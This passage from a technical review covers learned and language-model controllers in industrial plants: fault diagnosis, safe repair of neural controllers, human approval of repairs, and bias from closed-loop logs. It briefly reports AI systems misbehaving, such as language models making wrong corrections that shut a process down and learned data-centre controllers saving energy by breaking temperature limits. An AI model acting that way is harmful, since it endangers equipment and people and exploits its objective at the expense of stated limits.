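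The classifier isn't a safe default either. It diagnosed a fault in 14 of the test's 25 healthy runs, and these false alarms made up 14 of its 25 errors. That would be a serious defect on a site where most alarms are false. Kim chose a classifier that made enough mistakes to study, so the gap could be different with another one. A small check on data from a real semiconductor etching tool showed the opposite weakness, with deliberately wrong advice overturning six of 23 correct judgments.

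*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports better results. Alhazmi, of the chemical company SABIC, let language models supervise the same simulator by adjusting setpoints and switching on prepared protective functions. Before each decision, software gave the model a summary of trends, the time left before each limit was reached, and mass-balance residuals. The main model named the right cause in all 15 episodes that would otherwise have ended in a shutdown. Across all 39 episodes, the four configurations tested scored between 74% and 85%.

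These scores count an episode as correct if any diagnosis in it was right, and a model could make up to 12. In one episode counted as correct, a model identified a disturbance in composition, then changed its diagnosis to a feed loss that hadn't happened, and its corrections shut the process down. Two other episodes out of 156 ended in shutdowns. In one, the model misdiagnosed a composition problem as a sticking valve, and in the other it intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself.

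Alhazmi's simulation is weak grounds for setting aside the 2025 advice from CISA and its partner agencies that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. Alhazmi argues that the results contradict the view that such models are too erratic for safety-critical supervision. However, a fixed table of rules also prevented all the shutdowns, although it named the right cause in only 2 of 15 cases, so the process could stay safe without a correct diagnosis. The simulation also included no sensor faults, so it did not test whether the models could distinguish a leak from a drifting sensor.

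In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) instead used a diagnostic program based on physical models to find the fault, and a language model only to explain the result to operators. This avoids the losses Kim measured, as long as the explanation doesn't alter the diagnosis.

Language models can also mistake a symptom for the cause. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) tested them on failures in computer systems, not factories. With its best set of tools, one model chose the wrong root cause in 16.4% of cases, usually after considering the right one and dropping it. It tended to name a failure after the most prominent symptom, such as high processor load. In a factory, the most prominent symptom may be a valve that a feedback controller has moved in response to the fault.

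Written records also have gaps. *LMT* (2026) studied 97 alarms from one week on machines that handle chips during testing in a semiconductor factory. The wording of two related alarms rarely showed which had caused the other, and the sequences were short because operators often stopped the machine after an alarm. *Plant Memory* (2026) searched maintenance work orders for the causes of recurring failures and correctly identified 23 of 28. In three of the five errors, it attributed the failure to normal wear when the true cause was poor lubrication or moisture. For two of those three, the cause most often entered in the work orders was "life over", so the records themselves indicated the wrong repair.

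## How can a faulty controller be repaired without damaging what works?

Once engineers know the cause of a fault, they can look for the smallest change that removes it. Any change could break behaviour that was correct, so they have to retest everything it could affect. Recalibrating a sensor affects one input, while retraining a neural network may change how the controller acts in every state.

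### From the smallest change to the largest

The smallest repair corrects the controller's inputs and leaves the controller unchanged. If a tank's level sensor reads 0.3 m low, a technician recalibrates it. If the software converts units wrongly, a programmer fixes the conversion. Recalibration can make a controller trained on the old readings perform worse, so engineers should first run the controller on recent records with the corrected values and check that its actions still make sense.

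If the last update caused the fault, the site can roll back to the earlier version, which already has a service record. It must also restore the matching input scaling and limits, since a controller designed to receive a level in metres will produce wrong outputs if the software sends it a percentage. A rollback doesn't help if the flaw is older than the update, or if the process has changed since the earlier version last ran.

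Engineers can also tighten the limits around the controller to keep it out of the states where it fails, but this reduces output. If the tank's controller handles high inflows badly, engineers might lower its clamp from 1.0 to 0.7 m³ per minute, but filling the tank from 2.0 to 3.5 m then takes 15 minutes instead of 6. The flaw also remains in the network. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) point out in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* that when a method corrects only the outputs, the errors persist wherever someone reuses the network.

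The two remaining options change the learned rule. A patch changes it only in the states where it fails, while full retraining adjusts the whole network. Both make sense only if diagnosis has shown that the rule is at fault. *Causal Repair of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) goes further, arguing that a repair should change the network parameters that caused the failure. Full retraining is justified when the process has changed permanently, because the old rule may then be out of date in almost every state.

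### Why retraining breaks behaviour elsewhere

A neural network uses the same weights in many different states, so a change that corrects one action can alter others. The tank's rule from the attribution example, which has a single weight of 0.4, shows the effect:

inflow = 0.5 + 0.4 × (target − level)

Suppose the tank fills too fast when the level is 1 m below the target, and engineers retrain the rule on that case until the inflow drops from 0.9 to 0.7. This lowers the weight from 0.4 to 0.2, which also raises the inflow from 0.1 to 0.3 when the level is 1 m above the target, so the tank drains half as fast as before. A test of the filling case would not reveal this. A real network has thousands of weights and could often correct one behaviour without changing another, but ordinary training does not ensure that it will.

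Training a controller on a new task can make it worse at earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) measured this on a simulated car trained on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. The tasks differed only in the angle of the parking spaces. Two of the three algorithms tested lost much of their skill at the first task soon after training moved to the second.

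The other algorithm kept that skill until about step 1.25 million. It stores its last million steps and trains on samples from them, so it kept training on data from the first task long after the switch. It began to forget only as new steps replaced the old ones in storage. When Nolle and colleagues instead picked a task at random for every run, all three algorithms did about as well on each task as when trained on it alone. The networks therefore had enough capacity for all four tasks, and the order of the data caused the forgetting.

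Mixing tasks in this way requires developers to know them in advance, which Nolle and colleagues count as a drawback. In a repair, however, engineers already know the old conditions from the site's records, and they can replay those records alongside the new ones throughout retraining. Storing only the most recent million steps would not be enough for the tank. At one record a minute, they would cover less than two years, so the controller could forget how to handle a start-up that last happened three years ago. A site should therefore deliberately keep records of start-ups, rare products and past faults.

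Some reinforcement-learning algorithms can learn only from actions that the current version of the controller chose, so old records may mislead them. For one of these, Nolle and colleagues tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights:

loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier tasks, Fᵢ estimates how much those tasks depend on the weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The protection helped only a little. On a measure where zero means no forgetting, the algorithm scored −0.90 without it and −0.76 with the best settings. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports a similarly partial effect and cautions that most claims of success come from much simpler tasks, such as variants of digit recognition.

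More training also doesn't correct a badly specified objective. In the parallel parking task, one algorithm's success rate levelled off at around 60% even after a million steps, and Nolle and colleagues had to change the reward to improve it.

After a repair, engineers run regression tests to check for forgetting. They rerun situations that the old controller handled correctly and compare the results. Rare damage takes many tests to find. For a 95% chance of catching a defect that affects one situation in 100, engineers need about 300 randomly chosen tests. For one in 1,000, they need about 3,000.

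Lu and colleagues built such tests into the repair. They divided the possible starting states into small regions and used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the controller succeeds from every state in a region. Their algorithm then made small random changes to the network's weights. It rejected any change that made the controller fail from any of 100 sampled states in each region where the verifier had proved success. The table compares this protected repair with the same search without the rejection step. A region counts as fixed if the controller no longer fails from any of its sampled states.

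| Simulated task | Repair | Failing regions fixed | Regions that lost their proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle following a pipe | Unprotected | 730 of 896 | 9 of 141 |
| Underwater vehicle following a pipe | Protected | 730 of 896 | 0 of 141 |
| Car climbing out of a valley | Unprotected | 189 of 523 | 29 of 366 |
| Car climbing out of a valley | Protected | 123 of 523 | 0 of 366 |

Protection left no extra regions unrepaired on the first task, but on the second it left 66 unrepaired that the unprotected search had fixed. A region that lost its proof may still be safe, because the verifier sometimes fails to prove a true statement. The method does not guarantee that every proof survives, since it checks only samples during the repair and runs the verifier again at the end. *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues,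 2025) reports a later comparison with reinforcement learning, imitation and shielding, in which only the paper's method kept all the proofs while fixing further failures.

### Why a repair may have to act earlier than the violation

In most of the examples so far, the tank's valve could shut at once. Suppose instead that it can reduce the inflow, measured in m³ per minute, by at most 0.1 each minute. If the inflow is 1.0 and the valve starts to close when the level is 3.5 m, the inflow over the next five minutes is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The level rises to 3.70, 3.85, 3.95 and then 4.00 m, the height of the rim, where it stays. If the valve starts to close at 3.9 m, an overflow is already unavoidable, because even the reduced inflow would raise the level to 4.1 m a minute later.

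From 3.75 m, the level rises to 3.95 m after one minute of closing, which is within the limit, but reaches 4.10 m after another minute. A repair that checks only the next step would therefore accept a state from which the tank is bound to overflow. The losing set is the set of states from which a violation is unavoidable. For this tank, it consists of all levels above those in the table.

| Current inflow (m³/min) | Highest level from which the tank can still avoid an overflow |
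|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.50 m |
| 0.9 | 3.70 m |
| 0.8 | 3.85 m |
| 0.7 | 3.95 m |
| 0.6 or less | 4.00 m |

Suppose the learned controller instead holds the inflow steady until the level reaches 3.75 m, then closes the valve as fast as possible until the inflow is 0.5. From 3.0 m with an inflow of 1.0, the level goes to 3.25, 3.50, 3.75, 3.95 and 4.10 m. The controller's last two actions were the best available, so engineers who looked only at the minute of the overflow would find no action to correct. The mistake was holding the inflow steady when the level was 3.50 m, two decisions before the one that led directly to the spill.

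### Retraining on violations found by a monitor

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use a certificate to find such early mistakes. A certificate is a function B of the state that proves a controller safe if it meets three conditions:

- B is zero or positive in every state where the process may start.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
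- Wherever B is zero or positive, its rate of change under the controller is at least −B, so it can approach zero but never fall below it.

Safety filters use barrier functions based on the same principle to correct each action as it happens, whereas a certificate is meant to prove that the controller needs no correction.

For the tank, B could be the highest recoverable level in the table minus the current level. At 3.75 m with an inflow of 1.0, B is −0.25, which reveals the problem before the tank overflows. A monitor that detects only unsafe states would raise an alarm only after the tank had spilled, and retraining on that state would teach the controller little about when to start closing the valve.

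In this method, both the controller and the certificate are neural networks. A monitor checks many runs and flags every state that is unsafe or breaks one of the conditions. A training program then adjusts both networks, using a loss that is positive only where a condition fails, and the cycle repeats until the monitor finds no more violations. A second version of the monitor estimates how soon the system could reach a violation if it accelerated towards one as hard as physically possible, and flags the state if that time is too short.

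The method needs only a way to run the process or a simulation of it, not the equations of the process. Yu and colleagues tested it on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 other drones. They monitored 1,000 runs, retrained the networks, and measured the results over 50 further runs.

| Monitor used for the repair | Violations found | Share of time in safe states | Share of time the third condition held |
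|---|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | – | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | – |
| Certificate | 548 | 99.13% | 90.66% |
| Predictive, strictest selection | 146 | 99.06% | 90.11% |

The certificate monitor supplied fewer examples than the monitor that recorded only unsafe states, but training on them cut the drone's unsafe time by 86%, compared with 44% for the other monitor's examples. The choice of states in the training data therefore mattered more than their number.

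These are measurements, and Yu and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee correctness. Without equations, nobody can check the conditions in every state, and the third condition still failed about 9% of the time after the repair. The drone was still unsafe 0.87% of the time, which would be 12.5 minutes a day in a continuous process. A repaired controller could in principle be worse than the original, although this never happened in the experiments. Yu and colleagues recommend starting with a controller that is already safe at least 90% of the time. A factory would have to collect the violations in a simulator, so any errors in the simulator would affect the repair.

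### Patching the rule where a proof fails

If engineers have equations for the process, they can try to prove that the controller is safe and use a failed proof to find where it needs repair. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this called ReachECO. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into cells and assign one action to each cell. Kresse and colleagues use a kind of neural network that converts exactly into a logic circuit.

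The procedure begins with forward reachability analysis, which calculates boxes containing every state the process could reach in one step from the starting states, then repeats the calculation from those boxes. If no box contains an unsafe state and a further step adds no new states, the controller is safe for all time. For the tank with the slow valve, the analysis follows the level from 3.0 m to 4.10 m, where the proof fails.

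ReachECO then backtracks, starting at 3.95 m, the last state before the violation. It finds no better action there because the valve cannot close any faster. One step earlier, at 3.75 m, it finds no sequence of two safe steps. At 3.50 m, it searches for three safe steps and finds inflows of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which lead to 3.70, 3.85 and 3.95 m.

The repaired controller must take these actions. The old rule already closes the valve at 3.85 m, so the repair changes only two cells, those for 3.50 m with an inflow of 1.0 and 3.70 m with an inflow of 0.9. Without the second change, the controller would keep the inflow constant when the level is 3.70 m, and the tank would still overflow. ReachECO resumes the forward analysis from the first changed step, and the level now stops at 4.00 m.

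When there are many failures, two constraints may require different actions in the same cell. A solver then searches for one set of actions that satisfies every constraint while staying close to the old controller. If no such set exists, ReachECO backtracks further. The finished patch is a small circuit that detects the changed cells and adds a correction to the controller's output. The correction is exactly zero in every other cell, so the actions there stay the same.

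Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns as repaired is safe for the stated period, given correct bounds on how the process behaves. They also prove that the procedure always finishes, although it may return "unknown" instead of a repair. If it tries every possible action, it finds a repair whenever one exists within its approximations.

They tested it in simulations. In the first, a car had to avoid hitting a slower car in front, and each method repaired five trained controllers. The table gives the averages. Some methods received the exact losing set in advance, while others received only the rule that a collision was unsafe.

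| Method | Knew the losing set | Obtained a proof | Time | Share of actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Retraining on failures, same type of controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining on failures, ordinary neural network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| ReachECO, with full braking as its only alternative | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Further reinforcement learning, ordinary neural network | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

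The first two rows are the fairest comparison because both methods started with the same type of controller. To fix the same failures, retraining changed nearly every action, while ReachECO changed about one in twelve. The ordinary networks were safer to begin with, so their results are not directly comparable.

In the second simulation, a craft had to dock at a target. One of its three controllers was safe in only 75.9% of sampled runs. ReachECO repaired it in just over an hour by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Another controller needed no changes.

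The third simulation involved a car steering around obstacles. The controller had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but the proof failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, including some that the sampled runs almost never entered. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether sampling had missed a rare failure or the analysis was too cautious. Sampling could have missed one because 1,000 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

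### Repairing a certificate around a new hazard

A new hazard, such as a cabinet placed within reach of a robot arm, can make an unchanged controller unsafe. Its safety certificate then no longer covers the whole workspace. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that draws a box around the hazard and keeps the old controller and certificate everywhere outside it.

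Inside the box, the method tries the smallest change first:

1. It keeps an existing controller and adjusts only the last layer of the certificate's neural network. The conditions are linear in those weights, so a standard optimisation either finds suitable values or shows that there are none.
2. If there are none, it also adjusts the controller inside the box.
3. If it runs out of time, it retrains both the controller and the certificate, but only for the states inside the box.

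The final check is at the border, where control passes between the old rule and the new one. It confirms that whenever the process leaves one region, the other region's certificate covers the state the process is in.

Lv and colleagues prove that if the local certificate is valid and the border check succeeds, the process never enters the old or new unsafe states. Their method checks the conditions on a grid of points and adds a margin large enough to cover the states between them. The method requires equations for the process, an accurate position for the hazard, and limits on how quickly the process, the controller and the certificate can change from one state to the next.

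The method repaired every case in tests on four simulated benchmarks, with five obstacles added to each. The table compares it with global retraining, which builds a new controller and certificate for the whole state space and had a two-hour time limit.

| Benchmark | Global retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 s |
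| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11 s |
| Car climbing out of a valley | 1,114 s | 322 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | Failed | 932 s | 86 s |

Lv and colleagues report that local repair was on average 17.3 times as fast as global retraining where retraining succeeded, but that average covers only three cases, with speedups from 3.5 to 26 times. Global retraining failed for every later obstacle. Later local repairs were faster because they could reuse the certificate from an earlier repair. On the car and the pendulum, the first repair had to escalate to local retraining.

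After five obstacles, the repaired controllers' average reward was 16.2% lower than the original's. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because the route around an obstacle is longer.

The repair also depends on the size of the box. On the car and pendulum benchmarks, a box 0.6 times the standard size left too little room for a repair. At 1.4 times, the method had to retrain locally, which took 403 seconds for the car and 863 for the pendulum. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a box about twice the size of the obstacle.

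They also compared the method with a shield. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, the repairs took 95.7 seconds in total and every run succeeded. The shield took 573.2 seconds and intervened 1,354 times, and 97% of the runs succeeded. At about 2.9 seconds a run, the shield takes more time than the repairs after roughly 33 runs. If the obstacle will be gone sooner, the shield takes less time. It can also start working immediately, so a site could use a shield while it prepares a permanent repair.

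### From simulations to factories

None of the three methods has been tested in a factory. The experiments used simulated drones, ships, cars and standard control problems, most of them with only a few variables.

Like the guarantees of safety filters, the proofs hold only if the equations match the plant. If a clog reduces the outflow to 0.4, the level rises from 3.50 m to 3.75, 3.95 and 4.10 m, and the tank overflows despite the two-cell patch. If engineers include outflows from 0.4 to 0.5 in the reachability analysis, the repaired controller has to start closing the valve by the time the level reaches 3.25 m when the inflow is 1.0.

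System size is the other obstacle, as it is for shields. Dividing each of a reactor's ten variables into 20 intervals would produce about 10 trillion cells. ReachECO analyses only the cells that the process can reach, but Kresse and colleagues still call larger systems the most important challenge for future work. Lv and colleagues' grid would also grow quickly with the number of variables.

A factory could therefore try these proofs first on a single tank or robot axis whose equations are well known. For a large reactor, engineers would more likely have to retrain in a simulator, replay old records and rely on regression tests, without a proof that covers the whole process.

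### Automatic repair or human approval

The main argument for automatic repair is speed. Lv and colleagues designed their method to run while the system is in service, and many of its repairs took less than two minutes. But a factory with a good fallback controller rarely needs a repair that fast. If the fallback produces 5% less than the learned controller, using it for a full day while engineers work on the repair offline loses the equivalent of 1.2 hours of normal production.

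Automatic repair can also make a correct controller worse. The monitor in the earlier example checks every 15 minutes. If every alarm it raised triggered a repair, the controller would change about 39 times a year, and about 35 of those changes would follow false alarms. Even a real alarm may have a cause outside the controller, such as a clogged pipe. An intruder who can falsify readings could also use the repair system to change the controller's rule.

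Offline repair leaves time for diagnosis and for calculations too slow to run while the controller is operating. Lu and colleagues' verifier took an average of almost four minutes to check each region of the underwater vehicle's starting states. Checking all 2,000 regions therefore takes about 130 hours of processor time, although many processors can share the work.

CISA and its partner agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of industrial equipment without a human in the loop, and testing systems away from production where possible. This advice covers AI control in general, but it is relevant to programs that rewrite a controller in service because they have at least as much influence over the equipment as the controller itself. For safety functions, the functional-safety standard also discourages using AI to correct faults.

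Many learned controllers come from vendors, which may want to repair them remotely. The agencies advise operators to keep control over when AI features are switched on or off, and say vendors should disclose any sign that a product can take inappropriate action. A flaw found at one factory may exist in every copy of the controller, so other customers need to know about it before theirs fail.

Human approval is useful only if the reviewer can judge the change. An engineer can read a list of 39 cells with the old and new action for each and ask an operator whether the new actions make sense. Nobody can review thousands of changed weights this way, so approval of a retrained network depends almost entirely on its test results.

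A site can still automate the steps that it has tested in advance and can easily reverse. Software could switch to the fallback, tighten a limit or, if the process has not changed, restore the previous version of the controller. It could also prepare a patch and run the regression tests overnight, and an engineer would then confirm the diagnosis and decide whether to install the patch.

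## What goes wrong when a controller is retrained on data it helped to produce?

Operating records are attractive for training because they come from the real process and cost little to collect. But the controller chose most of the actions in them, and its choices influenced which states the process visited, when operators stepped in and which products inspectors examined. A training program that doesn't account for this can learn effects that don't exist, even if every sensor is accurate and nobody has tampered with the records.

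### How feedback can reverse an effect

Imagine a dryer heated by burning fuel. Let u be the position of its fuel valve, in percentage points above or below normal, and y its temperature, in degrees above or below target. One extra point of fuel raises the temperature by 2 degrees. Moisture in the incoming material, which nobody measures, shifts it by d:

y = 2u + d

The controller opens the valve by half a point for every degree that the dryer is too cold:

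u = −0.5y

If a wet batch would cool the dryer by 8 degrees, d is −8. Once the loop settles, the valve is 2 points above normal and the dryer is 4 degrees too cold, since 2 × 2 − 8 = −4. If a dry batch makes d equal to 4, the valve settles 1 point below normal and the dryer is 2 degrees too hot. In the log, more fuel always goes with a colder dryer.

Substituting the controller's rule into the process equation gives y = −y + d, and therefore

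y = d/2 and u = −d/4.

Every record lies on the line y = −2u. Fitting a straight line to the records by regressing y on u gives a slope of −2, although the true effect is +2. The retrained model therefore predicts that burning more fuel cools the dryer. A controller designed from this model would close the valve when the dryer is cold. If it closed the valve by half a point for each degree lost, the reduction in fuel would cool the dryer by another degree, and the temperature would never settle.

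The slope of −2 reflects the controller rather than the dryer, because any rule u = −ky gives a fitted slope of −1/k, whatever the fuel really does. A gentler controller with a k of 0.25 would give −4. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) shows more generally that, for linear processes with no signal from outside the loop, the fitted model tends towards minus the inverse of the controller.

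Collecting more records doesn't help. According to *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), fitting inputs directly to outputs can miss the true process even with infinite data. Measuring the moisture isn't enough either, because the fuel term u is always −d/4, where d is the moisture term. A fuel effect of 2 with a moisture effect of 1 therefore fits the log exactly as well as a fuel effect of −2 with no moisture effect.

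Real logs are usually less extreme, since setpoints change and processes respond with a delay. The prediction-error method, a standard approach, can work on closed-loop data, according to course material from Linköping University. It needs enough variation that doesn't come from the feedback, such as setpoint changes, and a model flexible enough to describe the disturbances as well as the process.

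### Test signals and their cost

Engineers can create that variation by adding a small random signal r to the valve command:

u = −0.5y + r

To recover the true effect, they use the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. Taking the covariance of the process equation with r gives

cov(y, r) = 2 cov(u, r) + cov(d, r).

The last term is zero, because a random number generator chose r without regard to the moisture. The true effect is therefore

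cov(y, r) / cov(u, r) = 2.

Solving the loop again confirms this. With the test signal r, y = r + d/2 and u = r/2 − d/4, so the covariance of r with y is the variance of r, and its covariance with u is half that. The valve receives only half the test signal because the controller counteracts the rest. The lecture slides *Conferencia Daniel Rivera* describe this as control action "eating away" at the excitation.

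Statisticians call r an instrumental variable. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses an injected signal this way for linear processes whose feedback rule is unknown.

A weaker test signal disturbs production less but takes longer to produce a result. In the table, the signal moves the dryer's valve command by a fixed amount each minute, up or down at random. The figures assume that the dryer settles within a minute and that the moisture effect is independent from one minute to the next and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees.

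| | No test signal | 0.4 points up or down | 2 points up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope from ordinary regression | −2 | −1.85 | 0 |
| Time to estimate the true effect with a standard error of 10% | – | 10,000 minutes (7 days) | 400 minutes (under 7 hours) |
| Share of time more than 6 degrees off target | 0.27% | 0.32% | 2.3% |
| Extra time more than 6 degrees off target during the test | – | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |

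Ordinary regression gives the wrong answer even when the log contains a test signal, so engineers have to record the signal, r, and use the ratio. The weaker signal keeps the dryer off target for slightly less time in total, but it requires a week of testing, during which the dryer itself may change.

Where a limit protects people or equipment, the test signal should pass through the same safety filter as any other action. The filter will sometimes reduce the signal, but this doesn't bias the ratio, because the derivation holds however u was chosen. Engineers only need to log the original r and the valve position that the filter allowed.

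Leaving the controller on during the test also helps to keep the process within its operating limits, as Rivera notes. Many precision motion systems can't run safely with it off, according to *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (2020). In that paper's example, fitting the measured input to the output gave a significantly biased result, while using the external signal removed the bias. This holds for linear systems, but in nonlinear ones an external signal only reduces the bias, as *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) points out.

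### A test in a sugar mill

Bitmead (2025), in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, describes such tests at the Victoria sugar mill in Queensland in the mid-1990s. Cane fell through a chute into rollers that crushed it. One controller adjusted the rollers' speed to keep the height of cane in the chute steady, and another adjusted a flap at the chute's exit to keep the rollers' torque steady. The two controllers had worked for years but become too slow as the mill processed more cane.

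The engineers added test signals of 30% of full scale to the speed and 20% to the flap. Bitmead calls these "quite disruptive", but differences between cane varieties would have masked smaller signals. The engineers expected to extract less juice during the tests, though nobody measured the loss.

The fitted models repeatedly showed that the flap had almost no effect on torque, which contradicted the reasoning behind the old controller. To check this, the engineers switched off the feedback and moved the flap. They watched for about eight minutes, until the chute was nearly full, and saw no appreciable change in torque. The old arrangement had worked indirectly. When the chute level rose, the rollers sped up, which lowered the torque. The second controller then opened the flap, which lowered the level.

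The first new controller was disappointing. Its model came from data collected under the slow old controller, and those data contained little information about fast responses. The engineers repeated the test with a faster controller in place, and the mill accepted the controller based on the resulting model.

The mill's engineers also discarded all the older data. Their small linear model could describe only one way of running the mill at a time, so the advice to replay old records to keep a network from forgetting didn't apply to it. A large network can use both old and new records, as long as each is labelled with the version of the controller that was running.

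### What steady operation leaves out

A good controller produces data from only a narrow range of conditions. If the tank's controller holds the level between 2.9 and 3.1 m, a year of one-minute steps yields 525,600 records, possibly none of them from above 3.8 m. The records then contain nothing about how to recover from a nearly full tank.

This matters most for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a controller from a fixed set of records without trying any actions on the process. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* explains that this approach is appealing because experimenting on a chemical plant may be too expensive or dangerous, and historical records already exist. The training program estimates the long-term result of each action and prefers the one with the best estimate, but it has little basis for estimating the results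 of actions that are not in the records.

Suppose that every available action has a true cost of 10. The estimates are close to 10 for actions that are common in the log, but for 20 actions that nobody tried, they have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of these 20 estimates will be about 4.4 on average, so the program will choose the untried action whose cost it underestimates most.

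Most methods therefore penalise actions that differ from those in the log. In *HOFLON*, Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) apply this idea to start-ups and product changes, which a few expert operators, many close to retirement, often still run by hand. One part of their method learns which combinations of state and action occurred in past start-ups and product changes. Another estimates the long-term reward of each action. During operation, an optimiser looks for actions with a high estimated reward that stay close to the recorded combinations. They tested the method on the start-up of a polymerisation reactor and a product change on a paper machine.

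A suitable weight for the penalty depends on the data and on the scale of the reward estimates. A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026), instead estimates rewards with Gaussian processes, which give an uncertainty with each prediction. The optimiser can then avoid actions whose reward is too uncertain.

This kind of penalty keeps the new controller close to the old one, which also limits how much the controller can improve. A site can make the log cover a wider range of conditions by adding planned tests or simulated records. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes supplementing historical data from thousands of sensors with simulated conditions that had not yet occurred in the company's buildings. However, engineers may have calibrated the simulator on closed-loop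 logs.

### A controller trained on the logs of a working data centre

The most detailed results from production equipment come from a large commercial data centre in China. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on historical records from two of the centre's server rooms, without a simulator. The controller reads about 80 values every few minutes and sets the fan speed and water valve of up to 11 cooling units.

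The records covered a narrow range because conventional PID controllers had produced them, and some fans had run at nearly constant speed for long periods. Zhan and colleagues made up for this partly with physical knowledge. They encoded in the network which sensors were near which cooling units, and required its predictions to be consistent when run forwards and backwards in time. They also penalized actions that differed from the recorded ones.

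The data centre's operator limited the risk by letting the controller run only four units in each room at first, then six, then all of them. The table gives the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Controller | Dates in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5–6 May | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| Learned, four units | 7–9 May | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| Learned, six units | 23–29 September | 3.6% | 5.1% |
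| Learned, all units | 24 hours in November (A), 2 days from 30 October (B) | 3.4% | 4.9% |

Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14% to 21% and no violation of the temperature limits in more than 2,000 hours. The lower figure is better supported, because the four-unit tests took place within days of the PID measurements and at similar server loads. The largest savings come from comparing autumn with May, so the season may account for part of them.

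They also compared several methods on a small test system with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where overheating would not affect customers. Two of the learned controllers saved energy by letting the air exceed the temperature limit. One of the two used a well-known offline method designed to be cautious about untried actions, so that kind of caution did not guarantee safe temperatures.

A data centre is an easier setting for a learned controller than many factories, because air temperature changes slowly and the equipment does the same job every day. Even there, the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

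### Proposed and applied actions

In the safety-filter example, the tank level was 3.6 m when the filter cut a proposed inflow of 1.0 m³ per minute to 0.7, and the level then rose by 0.1 m. If the training data pair the proposed 1.0 with that rise, they understate the effect of the proposed inflow, because an inflow of 1.0 would have raised the level by 0.25 m.

A controller retrained on these records will treat high inflows near the rim as harmless and propose them more often. The filter hides the mistake as long as it keeps working the same way. If someone later replaces the filter with a more permissive one, these inflows will reach the tank. At 3.8 m, the retrained model predicts that an inflow of 1.0 will raise the level to 3.9 m, but the true level would be 4.05 m and the tank would overflow.

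The pairs still correctly describe the tank and its filter together, so a controller trained on them can work well with that filter. But the site must retrain the controller whenever it changes the filter.

Training on the applied actions alone gives a correct model of the tank but leaves out the controller's repeated requests for 1.0. Engineers therefore also need the proposed actions to learn what is wrong with the controller.

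The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends keeping proposed and executed actions distinguishable in logs when a person takes over from a robot. It also recommends recording what triggered the takeover, when the robot resumed control and how the task ended.

### Learning from operators' corrections

Operators step in when something is going wrong, so the minutes after a takeover tend to be worse than average. A model fitted without that context can wrongly attribute the trouble to the operator's action, just as the regression attributed the cold dryer to the fuel. Marking each intervention lets engineers treat those minutes separately.

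In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how useful it is to label each action by whether a person or the robot chose it. They tested this on a real two-armed robot, with a person taking over when necessary. The system recorded each executed action and its label while the robot worked, and a training program used these records to update the robot's controller during the same session. The program ignored any 50-step stretch that contained both human and robot actions.

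One task was to pick up a screwdriver bit and insert it into a holder. The robot collected 41 successful attempts, with the person in control for only 3.7% of the time. Gu and colleagues then tested three versions of the training in 20 attempts each, without human help. Each attempt had two steps, so each version could complete up to 40. The version that used the marks completed 32 steps (80%), the version without them completed 26 (65%), and the version trained on the person's actions alone completed 27 (67.5%). The difference is encouraging, but it comes from one task and one training session per version.

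Marking who chose each action doesn't establish whether the action was good. In a simulation study with eight people, *Q-OIL* (2026) found that the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The participants were used to controlling robots remotely and tended to step in when progress stalled. Training that treats every correction as right will therefore copy many mistakes. Factory operators may do better on a process they know well, but a site should check this before giving their corrections extra weight.

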